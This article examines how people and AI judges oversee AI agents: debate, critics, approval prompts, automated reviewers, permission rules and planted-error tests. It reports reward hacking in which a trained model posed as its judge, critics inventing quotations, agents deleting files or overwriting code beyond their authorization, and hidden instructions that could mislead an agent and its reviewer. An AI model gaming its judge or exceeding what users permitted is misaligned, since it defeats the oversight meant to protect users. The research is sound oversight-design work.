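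The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the group started below 50%, and guessing would have raised its accuracy to about half. The 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so these judges may have done no better than chance. Their final accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher than the consultancy group's, but the interval for that difference is also wide, at roughly −6 to 24 points. The people who later held discussions provide better evidence that debate leaves judges above chance, since 63.0% of them were right after reading the debate.

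If the judges' mistakes were equally common in both directions, 57.6% accuracy would give a yes a likelihood ratio of 0.74, and the 88% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judges would give it a ratio of 0.14. Accuracy may have been lower in the newer study because its debaters had no hidden text from which to produce verified quotations. Participants mostly had to decide which of two fluent accounts to believe. Accuracy in consultancy was just under 50%, so if half the consultants were right, people believed the wrong ones at least as often as the right ones.

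Combining several people's answers helped more than letting them talk. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the debate data as group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confident individuals were also more often right. Of the pooled judges who had read debates, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

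Results for the AI judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate. The researchers wrote all the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them.

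### When a critic helps an AI judge

Debate can help even when the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. A stronger model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic using the same model could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

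The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly, even if most answers are correct.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change from adding the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
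| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that improved, the judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. So they became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as well as stricter.

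The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge summarized the critic's objection instead of testing it. It had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five judge-critic pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that improved were also the most capable.

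Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one objection may be enough for judging a single answer.

### Training against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original purpose of debate. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge gives the scores used to train another model. That model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to exploit people's mistakes.

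The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge saw only the solution in the baseline, but also saw a critique in the debate version, where the same model learned both to solve problems and to criticize solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept the solution six times, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

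Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The more important difference came after the peak. Without debate, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text in which the model posed as the judge or a critic. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer.

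This worked only with a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. Adding a rebuttal from the solver made the judge more reliable, so extra rounds can help in training even though they added nothing in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

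### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate depends on the honest side being able to find the flaw in an argument. Beth Barnes described how this can fail in a December 2020 post, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose an agent argues that a database migration is safe by breaking the claim into 500 smaller claims. Each looks plausible, but at least one is false. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which claim is false. A judge who expects a specific objection will side with the agent.

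Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. This lets the estimator express doubt spread over many steps. If each of the 500 claims independently had a 99.8% chance of being true, all of them would be true only about 37% of the time. The protocol's guarantee requires that the main conclusion not be too sensitive to tiny changes in the probabilities. The guarantee is a theoretical result, and the experiments described here used simpler rules.

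### Judges with predictable weaknesses

Random mistakes by a judge tend to average out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic mistakes could let dishonest debaters win and suggested that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much style alone can sway people. Each of the 369 participants read an AI debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or lean on facts introduced early. These changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The researchers used only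 rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

If both sides argue on equal terms, some of this effect might cancel out, since the honest side can write at length too. The danger is greatest when style helps dishonest arguments more than honest ones, and this experiment didn't test whether it does.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The stories may explain part of this difference, because the study used only four, and that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. An advantage for speaking first would be worrying for approval steps, where the agent's proposal normally comes first.

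Irving and colleagues foresaw some of these problems and suggested majority votes, training for judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Votes help only if the judges don't share the same weakness. When Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3% but didn't help seven copies of one model. Focusing on physical evidence may help individual judges. Liu and colleagues found that participants whose explanations did so were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people who reason well may look at such evidence more often, so telling everyone to do so might not help as much.

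### A justification without an opponent

An approval prompt that contains only the agent's own justification resembles consultancy, because in both, one AI system argues for a course of action, nobody argues against it, and a person decides. This comparison is an inference, since none of these experiments used approval prompts.

The closest match is open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that AI judges were equally convinced whether the system had chosen the right or the wrong answer, which makes their approval empty. When an opponent also argued, the judges accepted far fewer of the wrong choices and slightly fewer of the right ones.

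People can be just as easy to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants. When participants got no feedback on their answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they got feedback after each question, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. An approver who never hears how approved actions turned out is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

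The comparison is imperfect because consultants in most of these experiments were wrong half the time. A good agent is usually right, so believing it is often harmless. An approver may also know the task well or be able to open the files. The inference is strongest for a prompt such as "All tests pass. Merge this change?", where the approver has no information except the agent's claim.

### From questions to actions

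The judges in these studies answered questions with known answers, such as who committed the crime or whether a program was correct. They were not asked to approve an agent's actions. An action can be wrong because the user wouldn't want it, and a critic may know no more about the user's wishes than the agent does. A critic also can't quote evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as how an office in Canada will perform in three years.

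Harmful actions by real agents are also much rarer than wrong answers were in these experiments. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary conditions by using a model that was right about 75% of the time and telling participants that it was usually correct. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. With real agents, nearly all the objections might be to acceptable actions.

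Suppose that 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and that providing a 150-word critique of every action raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by three. The critiques would stop four more harmful actions and block about 29 more acceptable ones. At the earlier prices, those wrong rejections would cost $588. Reading the critiques at 240 words a minute would take more than ten hours and cost about $677. The critiques would therefore be worthwhile only if a harmful action cost more than about $316. A full debate like those in the study by Carro and colleagues can run to 600 words, which would take two and a half minutes to read. By comparison, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically answered a conventional prompt in 16 seconds.

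A critic that objected only when it found a problem would save most of that time, and the approver could learn something from its silence. But training can remove this advantage. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because its score depended on winning. An approver who sees an objection to every action may learn to skip objections as readily as approval prompts.

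The critic may also share the agent's weaknesses. If both use the same model and read the same vendor's note, instructions hidden in the note could mislead both. A hurried approver might also accept the critic's claims without opening the file it points to, as the gpt-oss judge did.

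## Choosing what to ask a person to approve

A good objection helps only if a person should be answering the question. Often a person shouldn't, because software could answer more reliably or because undoing an occasional mistake takes less work than checking every time. Anyone adding an approval step therefore has to choose between asking a person about each action and five other arrangements.

### Six arrangements

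Letting the agent *act and allow undo* takes the least of the user's time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the agent announces what it is doing and the user has a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. The user spends no time on actions that were fine, and judges an action's real effect instead of a prediction of it. But a 30-second window protects only users who are looking at the screen, and a longer one helps only if mistakes show before it closes.

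A *fixed rule* allows or forbids a type of action in advance, for example by letting the agent email only people inside the company. Software applies the rule the same way every time, and instructions hidden in a document can't create an exception. However, a rule can use only facts that software can read, and people tend to write rules that are too broad. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who permits a search tool so that the agent can find prices in a sales folder. The same permission later lets the agent search everything under `/home/`.

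An *automated reviewer* is a second AI model that judges each action in context before the harness executes it. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes the one in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI agents. Given a command such as `python script.py`, this reviewer can open the script before deciding. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can often find a safer way by itself. Only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption, but these figures don't measure how much harm the reviewer lets through. Anthropic reports that its own reviewer missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, down from 12% before improvements, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

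*Human approval of the action* asks a person to approve or refuse a particular payment, message or deletion before it happens. It works badly when the requests are frequent or hard to understand, and even a refusal can be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The researchers recommend letting users specify whether a refusal rules out one action or the whole approach.

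Asking a person to approve the plan replaces many small questions with one larger one, while changing direction is still easy. But the agent may later depart from the plan, so the harness has to compare the actual tool calls with what the person approved. Designers can also combine plan approval with approval of individual actions. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, users edited an agent's plan and then approved or changed each action.

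In *human review of the result*, a person examines the agent's finished work before anyone relies on it. The reviewer has more time and a complete product to examine. But any side effects have already happened, and a mistake at the start wastes all the work that followed. A plausible result can also hide a bad method, as when the agent in the biology laboratory used a single fly to represent the whole group.

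### A procedure for choosing

The following questions lead to one of the six. They begin with the options that take up nobody's attention.

1. *Can the agent's owner make the action cheap to undo?* If someone will notice a mistake while undoing it still works, and the harm until then is small, let the agent act.
2. *Can someone write down in advance what makes the action acceptable, using facts that software can read?* If so, use a fixed rule.
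3. *Does the approver know anything relevant that the software doesn't?* If not, use an automated reviewer. If even the few mistakes it misses would cost too much, forbid the action.
4. *What does that knowledge bear on?* If it concerns the goal or the method, ask about the plan. If it concerns a detail, such as the recipient or the wording, ask about the action. If it concerns the quality of work that can wait, have the person review the result.
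5. *Can the approver use what they know?* They have to see the relevant facts, have time to check them, and get the question seldom enough to keep reading it. If they can't, improve the display or ask about a larger unit of work. If that fails too, treat the action as one that nobody can approve.

A good first step is to ask only about irreversible actions, which removes most of the questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an AI model to classify tool calls made by customers' agents, and the model judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. If that rate held in the median coding session of 59 actions, a person would get about one question every two sessions. The figure is probably too low for this purpose, because the model looked at calls one at a time and could miss later losses, such as those from a changed backup schedule.

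### What a person can add

When software has already checked an action and found nothing wrong, a person's approval adds information only if that person would have rejected some of the harmful actions the software let through. The usual reason a person could catch these is that they have information the software doesn't have.

The person asked to approve an action may know things that software can't work out by studying the files more closely. They may know what they meant, such as which Dana should get the contract, or what they prefer, such as which of two logos looks better. They may also know whether somebody else has agreed, such as a customer whose photograph the agent would publish. But software can compare an invoice with a purchase order in milliseconds, and a person who clicks yes after that comparison adds very little.

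Li and colleagues' data support this argument. They collected 50 sessions from developers' daily work and found 291 points where an agent exceeded what its user had authorized. In one, an agent working on project A deleted a folder belonging to project B. When the researchers replayed the sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, it let 285 of these through. Deleting a local folder looks ordinary to a reviewer without information about what the user permitted.

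Li and colleagues' own software, ConLeash, detected 278 of the 291 crossings because it records the scope of each permission. Not every crossing does harm, and the comparison somewhat favored ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to label the crossings. Still, the result suggests that a person's advantage can end once they have told the software what they know, so asking them to repeat it at every step adds little.

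Software can also predict some of what people prefer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what an assistant should share about them in various situations. A model that used a person's earlier answers and those of similar people predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.9% when the model had no earlier answers from that person. Even the higher figure means that about one prediction in seven was wrong, which may be tolerable for sharing a shoe size but not a medical record.

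A person can help without knowing any extra facts if they make different mistakes from the agent, so the argument is too narrow in this respect. An automated reviewer that uses the agent's model may be fooled by the same hidden instructions in a vendor's note, whereas a person could see at once that the note is odd.

How much this helps depends on how often the reviewer and the person miss the same harmful actions. If the reviewer misses 10% of them, the person misses 60%, and their mistakes are independent, only 6% get past both. If the person misses everything the reviewer misses, 10% get past both. The limited evidence suggests that the mistakes overlap. In an Anthropic experiment with planted commands, people stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 16 expected if the mistakes were independent. A designer worried about shared mistakes could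 first try a reviewer built on a different model, or one that isn't shown the vendor's note.

Accountability is a separate reason to involve someone. Crootof and her coauthors' conditions for fair responsibility are power, information, judgment and time. A finance manager can meet them by setting refund limits, reading the monthly totals and being able to stop the agent. Clicking yes on every refund would put the manager's name on more records without giving the manager more information about the refunds. If a law or contract requires a signature for each item, the company has to collect it, but it shouldn't rely on the signature to prevent harm unless the signer can really check the item.

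### Rejected plans and rejected commands

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because people think about plans but approve individual requests without thinking, though there are other explanations.

A plan contains many decisions, so reviewers have more to object to. If each decision independently had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, a plan with 16 decisions would draw at least one 39% of the time, even if reviewers read no more carefully.

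Plans may also be wrong more often. An agent has to guess what the user wants when it writes a plan, whereas its later commands usually carry out what the user has already agreed to. Many objections to plans may be matters of taste, such as a preference for a different software library, and a user who rejects a plan may just want a second draft. People who ask to see a plan also probably intend to read it.

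Nobody has published the share of those plans that were bad, so the rejection rate can't show how good users are at catching bad ones. It does show that users often respond to a plan with something the agent hadn't anticipated, which is a good reason to ask about plans when the aim is to find out what the user wants. It is unknown whether asking also stops harmful actions.

Agents seem to need help choosing between approaches. In an analysis of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 11% were to get approval or confirmation for an action. Users are well placed to say which approach they want.

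### Standing permissions

Many users avoid approval requests by granting permission in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It puts the share with rules that allow any command at 5%, and the share with rules for interpreters such as Python at another 43%. In practice, an interpreter rule allows nearly as much, because a Python program can do almost anything. 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

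Some of these users may have good reasons. A programmer whose agent works on a disposable copy of a project has little to lose. But when Li and colleagues questioned 16 people who use agents, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.

This matters for systems that learn rules from their users' behavior. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the agent could stop asking about them. That is sensible for web searches, but someone who approves 200 Python commands in a row may have read none of them. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference.

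Offering narrower permissions may make people more willing to grant lasting ones, apparently because they can see what they are agreeing to. When ConLeash asks for approval, it offers several scopes, such as this file, this folder or the whole project. In a study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the entire tool. Their earlier choices with ConLeash then settled 41.9% of tool calls without another question.

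### When the rule is to ask

The simple argument for rules is that people decide better once, in advance, than dozens of times in the middle of their work. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and seven were overreach, meaning the user hadn't asked for them. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

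One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer let some actions through and asked the participant about the others. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Participants' own rules |
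|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

Participants mostly chose to decide case by case. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". As a result, 199 of the 245 overreaching actions in this group triggered approval prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically, so participants had individually approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

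If the participants who wrote rules had approved the actions returned to them only as often as the per-action group did, the rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost the same as per-action approval. When the rules decided an action without returning it, they blocked 31 of 46 overreaching actions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that people will write decisive rules than against decisive rules themselves. Every use of private information that day was overreach, so a rule of "never" would have stopped all of it without blocking any legitimate use. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", but they had no way of knowing what the assistant would ask for.

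It is harder to explain why these participants approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the per-action group. The strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, but this can't account for the whole gap, because 60% of the overreach went ahead even if each automatic block is counted as a refusal. Perhaps setting rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan couldn't test this. Some participants joined the rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger in the original sample.

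Overreach in this experiment wasn't always harmful. In the per-action group, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the call. If that action is excluded, the approval rates are still 32% with per-action approval and 61% with rules.

People's clicks also sometimes contradicted their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle similar situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later saw a matching overreaching action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds or clicked without thinking, so a click is an uncertain guide to what a person wants.

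The automated reviewer had sent all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Software practitioners already sort requests roughly as the procedure does. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access.

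More than half also said they would never let an agent use administrator rights, and 61.7% said they would never give it sensitive data. Such limits are good candidates for fixed rules because they are more specific than "delete something". But they are self-reported, and Yan's participants often approved actions they had said they would never approve.

When asked how they supervise agents, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect them, 52.3% check the finished work, 50.5% set limits in advance and 30.8% review changes step by step. Respondents could choose several answers, and many evidently use more than one method.

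In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving actions to monitoring the work as they gain experience, and it argues against laws that would require approval of every action.

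The evidence for closer monitoring is modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as granting agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Some of the increase in interruptions may occur because users who have turned off prompts can no longer stop the agent by answering no and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which is the kind of knowledge that makes a person useful. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

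Monitoring also needs an action that takes time. A programmer can stop a two-hour rewrite after ten minutes, but nobody can interrupt an email.

### Six requests from an office agent

Suppose a small company uses an agent for office work, and the agent proposes the six actions in the table. The scores describe each request from the approver's point of view.

| Request | Observability | Checking compared with doing | Feedback delay | Reversibility | Frequency | Arrangement |
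|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename 300 shared files | Good | Easy | Days | Easy, with a list of the old names | Weekly | Act and allow undo |
| Move a meeting | Good | Very easy for software | Minutes | Easy | Daily | Fixed rule |
| Refund a $40 order | Good | Easy for software | Weeks, if ever | Hard | 200 a month | Automated reviewer |
| Delete 2,000 old files | Poor for single files, good for the selection | Hard | Months or years | None once the trash is empty | Yearly | Human approval of the plan |
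| Publish a post | Good | Easy for someone who knows the company | Hours | Poor, since readers can copy it | Weekly | Human approval of the action |
| Choose a packaging supplier | Fair | Hard | Months | Good until someone signs | Yearly | Human review of the result |

When the agent renames files, it saves a list of old and new names, so a colleague who can't find something can restore the old name in seconds. The company should keep the list for longer than people usually take to look for a file. Having an approver read all 300 names beforehand would probably take longer than correcting the few that someone dislikes.

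A rule can let the agent move any meeting its user organized, as long as it gives at least a day's notice and picks a time in working hours when everyone is free. Software can check all of these conditions from the calendars. The calendars won't show that a colleague picks up a child at four, but the user may not know that either. The person whose consent matters is the colleague, who can decline the new invitation.

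A manager asked to approve a refund would look at the same order record as the AI, which shows what the customer bought, when it arrived and what they paid. Suppose 2% of the 200 monthly refunds are fraudulent and the manager does as well as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with a conventional prompt. The manager would stop about two of the four fraudulent refunds, saving $72. At the prices used earlier, wrongly refusing 16 honest customers and reviewing all 200 requests would cost about $387. An automated reviewer can read the customer's explanation as well as the record. Because a dishonest customer could hide instructions in that explanation, the company should also set a fixed limit on total refunds per day. A $4,000 refund would be rare and expensive enough to justify asking a person.

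*Deleting old files.* Nobody will check 2,000 files one at a time, and a mistake may not be noticed until an audit next year. But a person can judge the rule for selecting them, such as "everything from projects that closed before 2020, except contracts". They may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a former client is threatening to sue. The plan should show the rule, the number of files and a random sample. After approval, the harness should delete only files that match the rule, and keep them recoverable for as long as the company can afford to store them.

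A person approving a post for publication can read all of it in under a minute, and the request comes once a week, so they are likely to keep reading each one. The prompt should show the exact text, the picture and the account. The approver knows what the company wants to say in public and may know whether the customer in the picture has agreed to appear. If they don't know, they have to ask the customer, because they can't consent on the customer's behalf.

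*Choosing a supplier.* The agent compares five suppliers and recommends one. Nothing happens until someone signs, so a person can take an afternoon to review the comparison, open the sources for the prices that decide the ranking, and ask which suppliers the agent left out. It is up to the company to decide how much reliable delivery is worth compared with a low price, and if the research is expensive, it makes sense to decide this before the agent starts. Signing the contract is a separate action, which the agent should bring to someone authorized to sign it.

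## Testing an approval step with planted errors

The small company with the office agent will soon have a long log of approvals, but it won't be able to tell from the log which of them were mistakes. To find out how often its approvers stop harmful actions, the company needs some requests whose right answer it already knows. It can create harmless imitations of harmful requests, mix them in with the real ones, and count how many the approvers reject.

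Many airports already test their baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects pictures of guns, knives or bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who spot a fake threat learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to go back for training.

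### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic thinks its 97% approval rate suggests that many Claude Code users click through prompts out of habit. They may well do so, but as noted earlier, the rate alone can't show it. In the notation used earlier, the share of requests that people reject is

rejection rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

A 97% approval rate fixes the left side at 3% and leaves three unknowns on the right. Each of these invented groups of users would produce it:

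| Users | Base rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never make a mistake | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Catch just over half | 1% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Reject at random | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Reject only harmless requests | 0.1% | 0% | 3% |

The rate does limit how many harmful actions users could have caught, since they can't have caught more than they rejected in total. If an audit found that 10% of the proposals were harmful, users must have approved at least seven in ten of the harmful ones.

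In an earlier post, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93%. The rise since then could mean that users have become more careless, or that newer models propose fewer things worth rejecting.

### How to run the test

Before planting errors, the company should write down what counts as harmful, such as sending customer data to an outsider or deleting files that have no backup. Otherwise someone will argue afterwards that a missed test wasn't harmful. Two people can independently sort the draft tests into harmful and harmless, and the company can drop any they disagree about.

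In a planted test, the harness shows the approver an invented request at a random moment, records the answer without acting on it, and then shows the real request as usual. Approvers should know that tests happen, but not when.

Planted errors should be as hard to recognize as real harmful actions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, and the tool overwrote one of the project's source files. In another task, a command that updated a database also deleted three tables. A company that plants only obvious disk-wiping commands will not learn how likely it is to stop less obvious ones like these.

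The share of planted requests that approvers reject is the catch rate. The share of ordinary requests they reject is only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, because some ordinary requests are harmful too. Suppose approvers reject 4% of ordinary requests. If 2% of ordinary requests are harmful and approvers catch half of them, a quarter of the rejections are correct and the false-alarm rate is about 3.1%. Someone should therefore check the rejected requests for harmful ones, which won't take long because there are few rejections.

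The company can then compare its approvers with an imaginary one who rejects 4% of requests at random without reading them. That approver would catch about 4% of the planted errors, so a real catch rate of 6% would be barely better than chance.

It also helps to have a real colleague play this part by looking at only the time, type and length of each request and guessing which ones are planted. If the colleague does better than chance, something other than danger distinguishes the tests from real requests, such as a slight delay before they appear, and the approvers may be reacting to that.

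### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then checked how its automated reviewer, auto mode, handled the same commands.

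| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The standard error of the human catch rate is

√(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*) = √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) ≈ 1.06 percentage points

which gives a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.6%. Chance can't explain the gap between people and auto mode either, because in 800 of the 806 cases where they disagreed, auto mode was the one that blocked the command.

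The larger uncertainty is whether the testers resemble the people who normally answer these prompts. A developer has a strong reason to stop a command that would wipe their own project, but the testers had no project to lose, and some may have realized that nothing in the test environment mattered. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful, but probably not enough to make up for having nothing at stake.

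Anthropic's post doesn't give the testers' false-alarm rate, which affects the value of their rejections much more than the value of their approvals. If the testers never rejected a harmless command, the likelihood ratio of an approval was 0.86, the lowest it could have been. If they rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, the ratio was 0.89, and an approval reduced the odds of harm by only 11%. If they rejected 13.6%, their approvals were empty. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, a rejection would have multiplied the odds of harm by about 4.5.

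Judging auto mode also requires knowing its false-alarm rate. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These cases were subtler than the commands in the experiment. When auto mode missed one, it had usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to, for instance by treating "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

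Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That's no reason to dismiss a gap of 75 points, but an independent group should repeat the test with its own commands and developers working on their own projects. Until then, the experiment is good evidence that hired testers rarely stop even an obviously dangerous command, but weak evidence about how often developers would stop one in their own work.

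### Early and late in a session

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habituation could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who answered quickly from the start and might have missed the command early on too.

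Long sessions don't always make people worse at spotting problems. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who examined mammograms (breast X-rays) from more than a million women in England. The specialists found cancers at about the same rate throughout runs of up to 200 women's mammograms without a break. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a run to 3.24% by the 200th woman, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

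These specialists chose their own pace and breaks, and their only task was finding cancers, whereas an approval prompt interrupts other work. Their results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show that a company has to measure the decline in its own approvers.

The mammography study also suggests how to do this. In part of the data, two specialists examined the same women in opposite orders, so harder cases at one end of a session couldn't explain the pattern. A company can likewise give two approvers the same planted tests in opposite orders, and test each approver both early and late in a session.

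### Harm in flagged sessions

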